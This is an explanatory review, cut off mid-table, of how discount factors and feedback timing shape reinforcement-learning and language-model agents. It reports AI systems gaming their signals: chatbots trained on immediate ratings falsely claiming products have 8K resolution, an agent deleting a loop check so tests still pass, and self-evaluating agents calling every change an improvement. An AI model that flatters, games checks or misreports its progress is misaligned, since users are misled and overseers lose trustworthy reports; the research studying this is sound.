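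Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) explain in *POMRL* that errors accumulate because each step of a forecast builds on the one before, so an agent that looks fewer steps ahead accumulates fewer errors.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning this way. Let H be the effective horizon the agent uses for planning, Hₑ the longer one that defines success, and R the largest reward possible in one step. Written in terms of these horizons, their bound is

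loss ≤ R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH²ε, where ε = √[ln(2SAP/d) / 2n].

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and P the number of plans that could turn out to be the best. The agent has observed each action n times in each state, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − d. The first part of the bound is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it shrinks as H grows. The second part is the loss from errors in the estimates. It grows with the square of H and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

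For example, let R be 1, Hₑ be 100 and ε be 0.025.

| Planning horizon H | Cost of looking less far ahead | Cost of errors | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.05 | 99.05 |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The bound is lowest when H is 1/(4ε), which is 10 steps here. Quadrupling the data halves ε and so doubles the best horizon, if we ignore small changes in the logarithm.

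The bound shows the direction of the effect better than its size. No agent in this example could lose more than 100, so a guarantee that the loss will not exceed 95 is of little use. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) applied the bound to small random environments and found that it favors the full horizon only above 900,000 samples.

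Jiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and judged success using a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. The agents planned using data from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. Planning with a lower γ could give better results, and the best value tended to rise with the amount of data. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. The agents could not collect more data, however, and tiny random environments may not resemble real jobs.

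Designers who use large neural networks have another reason to avoid setting γ too close to 1. Tessler and Mannor trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with γ between 0.9 and 1, and compared their total undiscounted reward. Performance was best at about 0.99. They attribute the poorer results at lower values to short horizons, and at higher values to noise that makes learning unstable.

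Tessler and Mannor kept the short horizon but changed the rewards. In the four-period example with γ at 0.5, a designer could multiply the reward in period 2 by 2, in period 3 by 4 and in period 4 by 8. This exactly offsets the discounting, so the discounted returns are 10 and 16. They had a program learn such substitute rewards from completed episodes, and performance on Hopper improved for values of γ up to 0.99. Their method did not solve the instability above 0.99. It also cannot work when γ is 0, because later rewards are then multiplied by zero, whatever their size.

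### Language-model agents with one reward at the end

The choice of horizon matters more for language-model agents because their tasks are long. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on training language models, that an agent's run often takes 10 to more than 100 turns. In each turn, the model writes a response or uses a tool, then receives the result. The reward usually comes only at the end and depends on whether the task succeeded.

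In one setup that Zhang describes, agents fixing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per run, or about 2,000 tokens per turn. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 turns if the program discounts once per turn, which is enough to cover an average run. If it discounts once per token, the horizon is 100 tokens, about a twentieth of a turn.

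Many current methods do not discount. For example, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses one reward at the end and sets γ to 1. A separate setting controls how credit for the outcome spreads back to earlier actions, reducing it once per turn instead of once per token.

A single undiscounted reward at the end gives no advantage to early results. In the four-period example, that reward would be 10 or 16. But it contains little information about which actions helped. Zhang points out that if one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a run, dozens of correct later turns receive the same penalty.

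GRPO, a common training method, has this weakness. It runs the same task several times, compares the final rewards, and reinforces every turn of the better runs. If all the runs fail, the model learns nothing from the task. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give credit at each turn without teaching the agent to chase early progress.

### Paying for verified progress

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent after every turn by running the tests that decide whether the task has succeeded. The reward for a turn is half the change in the fraction of tests passed. One example task, moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off two other alarms, requires passing three tests. An agent that only reads the list of alarms and stops scores 0, while one that moves the wake-up alarm but turns off only one of the others scores 0.33. Full success adds a final reward of 1,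 for a total of 1.5. With only a final reward, the two failures would get the same reward.

To decide how much to strengthen each turn, the program adds up all the rewards from that turn onward. When γ is 1, a turn that temporarily breaks something loses no reward if later turns repair it, because the loss and the recovery cancel. Learning a long plan requires this if things have to get worse before they get better.

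These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, except that the program deliberately does not subtract the agent's potential at the end, so a failed run keeps credit for partial progress. If the program did subtract it, failed runs would all score the same again, and the model could learn less from them.

Ma and colleagues prove that this is safe if the agent can learn to complete the task every time. It may not be safe otherwise. Suppose one plan succeeds 30% of the time and passes no tests when it fails, so it scores 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45, on average. Another plan never succeeds but always passes 95% of the tests, so it scores 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and training would favor it.

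### What discounting costs at each turn

Ma and colleagues also show how much discounting penalizes longer work. If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the program multiplies it by γ once more. Earlier turns therefore lose a fraction 1−γ of the discounted value of those rewards. At γ = 0.95, the loss is 5% for each added turn, and at γ = 1 it is zero. The penalty is the same whether the added turn was wasted or spent on careful preparation.

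In the four-period example with γ at 0.8, the long plan is worth 9.1 and the short plan 8.2. If the long plan needs one extra period of preparation, its value falls by 20% to 7.3, below that of the short plan.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the discount factor γ on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks across simulated apps. They trained models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters and ran each training setup three times. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, respectively. With γ at 0.95, the two larger models did worse than under ordinary GRPO, so discounting more than canceled the benefit of the turn rewards.

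The results for the 9-billion-parameter model show where the losses occurred.

| Difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The discounted model took fewer turns at every difficulty level, and its success rate on hard tasks fell by about half. Its effective horizon was 20 turns, which is short for tasks that take 31 turns.

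The training data point to the same cause. Ma and colleagues looked at tasks on which every run in a group had succeeded. With γ at 0.95, the shortest run received the highest average credit in more than 90% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same runs with γ at 1, the shortest run received the highest average in only 5% to 16% of groups, depending on model size.

This is unusually direct evidence that a training setting can make a language model give up steps it needs. But the experiment measured run length and success. It did not have agents choose between a plan with early results and one with late results, so it does not measure short-termism in the full sense.

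Turn rewards clearly helped when γ was 1, raising ProCredit's task completion rate about 4 to 5 percentage points above GRPO's at each model size. Adding partial progress to the score for the whole run, without crediting it to particular turns, gave no consistent benefit. Frequent feedback helped these agents because it showed which turns had made progress.

### Turn credits based on the likely answer

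Many tasks have no tests that a program can run partway through. For questions that require long searches, *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress using a second copy of the language model that does not change during training. After each tool call, this copy calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The tool call earns credit if it raises this probability and loses credit if it lowers it.

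In the basic version, each turn's credit is the change in a single measure of progress. The credits therefore add up to the measure's final value minus its starting value, so an agent cannot increase the total by adding pointless searches.

The version Tao and colleagues tested does not cancel exactly. A search may produce only a list of links, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. To reward the search as well, they give each turn a weighted average of the changes over three turns, starting with its own, with later changes discounted at 0.8. They also add credit for the final outcome.

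Across four benchmarks, this method averaged 34.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 29.5 for GRPO with only a final reward. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 38.1 and 32.5. In further tests with the smaller model on one benchmark, giving turn credits too much weight reduced the score from 35.6 to 31.1, close to GRPO's 30.0 without them. Looking too many turns ahead reduced the score to 28.9. Tao and colleagues suggest that loosely related later turns add noise, which resembles the argument for short horizons in the work on planning. Each of these further tests was a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

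Cancellation over the whole run does not fully protect a long plan in TRACE, because its turn credits extend only three turns ahead, whereas ProCredit credits a turn with everything that follows. A step that makes the answer seem less likely now but helps ten turns later would lose turn credit, and only the final outcome reward could make up for the loss. Tao and colleagues measured whether agents answered correctly, but not whether they avoided such steps.

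### Discounting compared with a manager's review

A discount factor makes late results count for less in an agent's decisions, just as the risk of failing a review does. A principal may use discounting or early reviews for a similar reason. Long forecasts are unreliable, and both a short horizon and an early review limit how much depends on them.

A discount factor applies whether or not anyone checks the work. If a designer sets γ to 0.7, the agent is still trained to follow the short plan, even if the designer never looks at interim figures. Recording the running total after every step doesn't prevent the agent from being trained to follow the long plan, provided the designer sets γ to 1 and pays a reward only for the final total. Interim information affects training only if the reward depends on it.

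The repair workers in Spain did worse with weekly reports than with detailed monthly ones, although their bonus was the same. Unlike those workers, an agent cannot be distracted by a figure that only its designer sees.

An interim result matters if the designer acts on it, even if γ and the reward stay the same. For example, the designer might end weak runs early or keep the version of a model with the best early scores. Successive halving discards slow starters in this way.

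Investors in Stein's model have to guess what this year's earnings mean, whereas a program can add up an agent's actual returns over a full episode. But when a person rates the agent's work before its results are known, and training uses that rating as the reward, the reward depends on the person's guess about those results.

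## Training on feedback given before the consequences are known

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. People usually give these ratings during a conversation or just after it, before anyone has acted on the advice. Such ratings measure how good the advice seemed at the time, so training on them makes the chatbot better at giving advice that seems good when it is rated.

### How ratings become a reward

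Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgments into a number that a training program can increase. It usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.

After collecting thousands of these choices, the designers train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. They adjust the scores until they fit the raters' choices under the formula

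probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, A's score should be about 1.4 higher.

The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them in place of a person. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and penalizes the language model for drifting too far from the original model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this step. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

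Companies combine ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company tries to balance these signals because their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

Raising the discount factor γ does not make a chatbot trained this way more far-sighted, because the rating is the last reward in the episode and there are no later rewards for γ to weight.

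### A rating is a forecast

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that falsely claims two of them have 8K will please the customer more than one that admits none do. It will also get the better rating if the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this kind of rating as a forecast. What matters to the user is U, the discounted sum of the benefits and losses that follow the conversation. The user cannot observe U yet, so the rating depends on an estimate of it. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates:

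- The foresight value is the U that the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the U that a separate model of the world predicts, without relying on what the chatbot said about the options.

The user's decision depends on the conversation in both cases, but in the second, the chatbot's claims cannot change how that decision turns out. For example, a television without 8K is a bad purchase regardless of what the chatbot said about it.

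A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, and training on immediate ratings reinforces both. A suspicious rater could mark down every optimistic answer, much as Stein's investors correct for hidden borrowing. But an honest chatbot would then get less credit than it deserves, like the patient agent whose evaluator expects the short plan.

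### When people reward one action at a time

The timing of human feedback was already a problem long before chatbots, when people trained simple agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier projects of this kind had used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, while designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its value.

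Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, set the discount factor γ to 0. The agent learned to predict how much the trainer would approve of each action, then took the action with the highest predicted approval. Some safety researchers favor the same setting for agents whose overseers approve plans in advance.

A low discount factor (γ) suits this feedback because a trainer who rewards a step toward the goal is already thinking about where the step leads. The reward is closer to a judgment of the action's long-run value than to a measure of its immediate benefit, so adding up many such rewards counts the same progress repeatedly.

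People are also generous with rewards. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, including some whose agents could barely play Tetris. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

This generosity creates what Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem. If an agent can walk in a circle and receive more reward than punishment on each lap, then with γ at 1 it maximizes its total reward by circling forever, because reaching the goal ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, a circle that yields an average of 0.5 per step has a total discounted reward of about 50, which may be more than the trainer gives on the way to the goal. The agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles had the same problem, but its designers had programmed the reward.

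Knox and Stone first tested this with reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance when γ was 1, and 18 did when γ was 0.99. The failing agents generally collected more predicted approval than the successful ones. But the trainers had worked with an agent whose γ was 0, and they might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one.

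A second experiment removed this mismatch. Knox and Stone randomly assigned 42 people to train an agent in a small grid with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose, although some trainers adapted by using more punishment. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one circuit with a positive total reward. Each value of γ had only 7 to 10 trainers, but the difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was too large to attribute to chance.

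A high γ can still work if the task has no end. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, changed the grid so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and later rewards still counted. The agent no longer gave up future reward by finishing, and it learned well with γ at 0.99. It also adapted better to changes in the grid, because it had learned where the goal was instead of a fixed series of steps. But some of the problems returned when the agent mainly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many learning methods do.

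Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore helps only if the rewards measure what we want the agent to achieve. If they measure approval instead, a higher γ can teach the agent to seek more approval even when that means doing the task less well.

### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues kept the usual training methods but changed when the rater judges. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), first simulates what the user does with the advice and how it turns out. The rater sees that outcome before choosing between two conversations. Simulation is faster than waiting for real results, and nobody suffers the consequences of bad advice.

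They tested the method on chatbots that help users choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Every case has three options, each with a price and eight other features, such as a laptop's memory or a restaurant's wine list. The chatbot has access to the true features, but the user has to ask about them.

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on comparisons made by a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the user and the rater and simulated the outcomes. With immediate feedback, the larger model compared two conversations without information about how the decisions had turned out. With hindsight feedback, it first received some facts about the outcome, such as whether the product met the user's requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

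"True utility" measures the real benefit to the user. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
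|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings while leaving simulated customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. As training went on, ratings rose while true utility fell. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

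Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO, which lets the chatbot try new answers during training, than under DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. This makes sense if the chatbot is exploiting a weakness in the ratings, since trying new answers gives it more chances to find one.

The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. Training on shopping feedback also affected performance outside shopping. On questions that test whether a model can recognize made-up answers, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

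### How good the simulation has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead users, because the simulation's errors do not depend on what the chatbot says. True utility stayed positive even when the simulation used the chatbot's own, much smaller model, which supports this argument.

But some simulator errors would still train the chatbot to give bad advice. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, unsuitable purchases score −0.6 on average and the chatbot still learns to avoid them. If it reports that 60% of unsuitable purchases went well, they average 0.2 and the chatbot learns to recommend them over buying nothing.

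The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one step, and γ is the user's discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the largest possible error is 9 when N is 0, 3.1 when N is 10 and 0.05 when N is 50.

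Feedback given in hindsight can therefore favor the wrong plan if it comes before the later consequences are known, just as training episodes that end after period 3 favor the short plan in the four-period example.

### A test with 200 people

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each received a shopping requirement, asked one of two chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants immediately rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

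| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the first chatbot, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a customer's satisfaction was no sign of a good purchase. The correlation was significant for the second chatbot.

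This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can change what a chatbot learns. But both models were small even by the standards of 2025, and each decision took only one step. The simulated outcome mostly revealed a fact the chatbot already had, such as a screen's resolution. A long project is harder to simulate because its results depend on many later choices, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage tasks will need more adaptive simulation. The 200 participants tested the finished chatbots, but the feedback in training came from a language model.

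### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of helping them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and because the changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from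 this case how much the buttons contributed.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the new training signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at which buttons they pressed, which answers they preferred and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the users seemed to like it.

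The newsletter Interconnects said instead that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An independent rater would have less reason to enjoy the flattery. But that rater would still have to guess whether the advice will work, so changing the rater solves only part of the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. By August 2025, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits reflect a longer period of use than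 a button press does, but people can return to a chatbot out of habit or because it flatters them.

Approval and benefit can also diverge in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over personal judgments and decisions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may be a poor training signal, though some people may want to defer to an AI and would still want to later.

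### Ratings collected days later

Asking people to rate advice again after they have used it avoids the need for a simulation. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. It asks for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework. If the user later opens an email that appears related, the extension shows the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

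Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of trust in the answer 40 times, lowering it 32 times. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

The fall in trust was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). But the study tested five kinds of rating, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 21% of the time. A related email does not prove that the person acted on the advice. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings in everyday use, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not use the ratings to train a model.

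*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists longer trials, lasting three to twelve weeks, that examined effects such as loneliness, dependence on chatbots and changes in how people see their relationships. It proposes building such measures into training so that models serve people's long-term well-being instead of short-term engagement. The trials measured chatbots' effects on people, but training on those measures remains a proposal.

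One obstacle to training on delayed feedback is the wait. If training needed 100 rounds of feedback and each took 44 hours, the waiting alone would last about six months. Designers could avoid most of this wait by collecting delayed ratings once and training a reward model to predict them. But the reward model would have to score new conversations before their consequences were known, and a chatbot might learn to exploit its mistakes. Designers would still need fresh delayed ratings to check for this.

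Waiting also does not help if the agent's decisions keep the evidence from appearing. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who lets a shop's shelves run empty. The sales records do not include customers who left without buying, so even a reviewer who reads the records weeks later may conclude that demand was low. The paper also describes customers who cut their orders weeks after a delivery falls short. That loss does appear in the records, but the reviewer has to connect it to the earlier decision.

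## What AI agents do when long work is checked in stages

An AI agent trained to pass the next check may do work that passes now but causes problems later. Most coding benchmarks cannot detect this because they give the agent one task, test the result and stop. Several benchmarks from 2026 make the agent continue from its own earlier work, so poor early choices can affect later results.

### Extending the same program again and again

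*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its existing code to meet new requirements at each later one.

One problem asks for a code search tool. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to handle Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent can finish the first checkpoint quickly by writing rules for Python throughout the program, but it will have to rewrite much of the program later. Building a general way to read any language takes more work at the start and less afterwards, much like the long plan in the four-period example.

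The requirements specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself. It never sees the tests or their results. The tests check the main features, error handling, less obvious cases and everything that earlier checkpoints required. A checkpoint counts as solved only if every test passes, so one unrepaired mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

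The study covered 15 models: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six OpenAI models from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. None solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if we ignore the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints.

Code can pass every test and still be hard to extend, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decay. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They give each function a mass:

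mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16 and five functions of 25 lines, each with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/260, or 0.62. If the agent split the large function into several simple ones, erosion would fall to 0.

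The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7 put most of the program's command handling in a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared helper.

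For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects written by people, using up to 30 saved versions of each.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was therefore 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human projects' code. The rates of decline are harder to compare, because a step is a new set of features for an agent, while for a human project it is the gap between two sampled versions. The human projects are also all still maintained, so the sample may leave out the worst human code, which may have been in projects that their owners abandoned.

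Better instructions improved the code at the start. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required the agent to plan before writing. With GPT 5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 under the first prompt and 0.29 under the second. But the code generally still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint about as fast as before. GPT 5.4 was the exception, and its code improved over time under the first prompt. Both prompts also lowered the share of checkpoints that GPT 5.5 solved, from 14.8% to 9.2% under the first and 8.2% under the second.

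Orlanski and colleagues found that code got messier over three to eight checkpoints, but they found little sign that erosion itself reduced later success. Erosion at one checkpoint was almost unrelated to the share of tests passed at the next (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly related to the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better than erosion did.

Agents passed all the tests of the main features at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones. But the last checkpoints may simply be harder, and no agent attempted them starting from clean code.

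### Separating hard tasks from damaged code

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as moving to a new version of a database library. In one condition, the agent worked through a project's milestones in sequence and built on its own code. In the other, it started each milestone from the correct code that people had written.

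The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is the share of changed test results that are improvements. If an agent makes 8 of 10 required tests pass but breaks 8 others, its recall is 80%, its precision is 53% after a small correction, and its score is 64%.

The 12 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Scores exceeded 80% when agents started from correct code, but when they did the tasks in sequence, the best score was 38%, by Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

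The 80% figure is partly due to the study's design, because reviewers revised the task descriptions until strong agents could complete most milestones separately. But agents received the same descriptions in both conditions, so the gap still reflects the effect of working in sequence.

Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate but broke more and more of what already worked. Deng and colleagues used another model to classify the causes of these failures in Opus 4.6's runs. About 57% came from logic errors, in which the agent had the right goal but wrote faulty code. These faults then carried over into later milestones. This pattern looks more like ordinary mistakes accumulating than a preference for early results.

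Some of the agents' changes look short-sighted. One task required a program to report an error when someone used a loop command outside a loop. The agent suppressed the error in every block of code and deleted the function that detected loops. The tests still passed because of a fallback elsewhere in the program, but the deletion made later work on that part of the program harder. Deng and colleagues chose this example by hand and did not count how often agents made such changes.

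Agents can also break working features even when they receive test results throughout. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models from eight providers on maintaining real projects and found that they struggled to avoid such damage. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses 226 of *SWE-CI*'s tasks, explains the procedure. Each task starts from an old version of a project and takes its goal from the tests of a later version. The benchmark runs the tests after every round of work. One agent then turns the failures into instructions and a second agent changes the code, so a lack of feedback cannot explain the damage.

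### A shop where some results arrive late

The consequences of business decisions arrive at different speeds. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 days in a simulation based on demand for 98,843 real products. Every 12 hours, the agent could add or drop products and change prices. An order used cash immediately, but payment came only after delivery, as did many refunds and bad reviews. The benchmark counted only the shop's net assets at the end.

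Eight models ran the shop three times in each of two software frameworks. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the richer framework, finished with about 59,000 yuan on average. Three people with no experience of running an online shop averaged 218,000. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and framework made more than a program that followed fixed rules, which made 24,000.

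Many agents did less and less as the year went on. In the simpler framework, Qwen3.7-Max went from acting at 68% of its opportunities to acting at 23%. Checks for supplier problems, which show up quickly, grew from 14% to 34% of the actions it did take, while it did little to find new products. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then took no action at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. The people acted at every opportunity, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted at almost every one in the simpler framework.

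The agents could look up the shop's finances at any time, but no reviewer judged the interim figures. They neglected long-term work even without a review to satisfy, as agents did with the simulated software company in CEO-Bench.

### Agents that grade their own progress

Some agents work in a loop where they make a change, judge whether it helped and continue, with nobody else checking. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a web service that ran this way for six weeks. The loop counted new analysis as progress and approved all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, measures such as visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

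Park and Choi then ran a small controlled experiment in which an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. Simulated visitors determined the true number of sign-ups, which the agent could not look up. Each run had six cycles, and the system undid any change that the evaluator rejected. Only the evaluator differed between runs. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decided whether to keep a change | Kept changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
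|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113 | 113 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements. The first few usually were, because the site had obvious faults. Later it added things like customer testimonials, which sounded sensible but reduced sign-ups in the simulation.

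The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. When Park and Choi replaced the goal with a checklist that the model could verify from the files alone, it stopped approving useless changes. Its problem in the first task was therefore a lack of information. The size of these effects depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors, and each figure comes from only three runs.

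Every evaluator in this experiment reviewed the work after every cycle, so the experiment shows what a reviewer needs to see but not how often to review. The evaluator with the best results kept only changes that raised sign-ups immediately. This could harm some long plans, because it would reject a step that lowered sign-ups at first but raised them later. Park and Choi acknowledge this risk, but the experiment did not test it because their simulated visitors responded to each change immediately.

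### Why the agents' work declined

The coding and simulated shop results fit the idea that training agents to pass immediate tests teaches them to neglect what comes later. The results also fit several other explanations, and the study designs rule out only some of them.

| Possible cause | Checkpoints | Milestones | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know more work would follow | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
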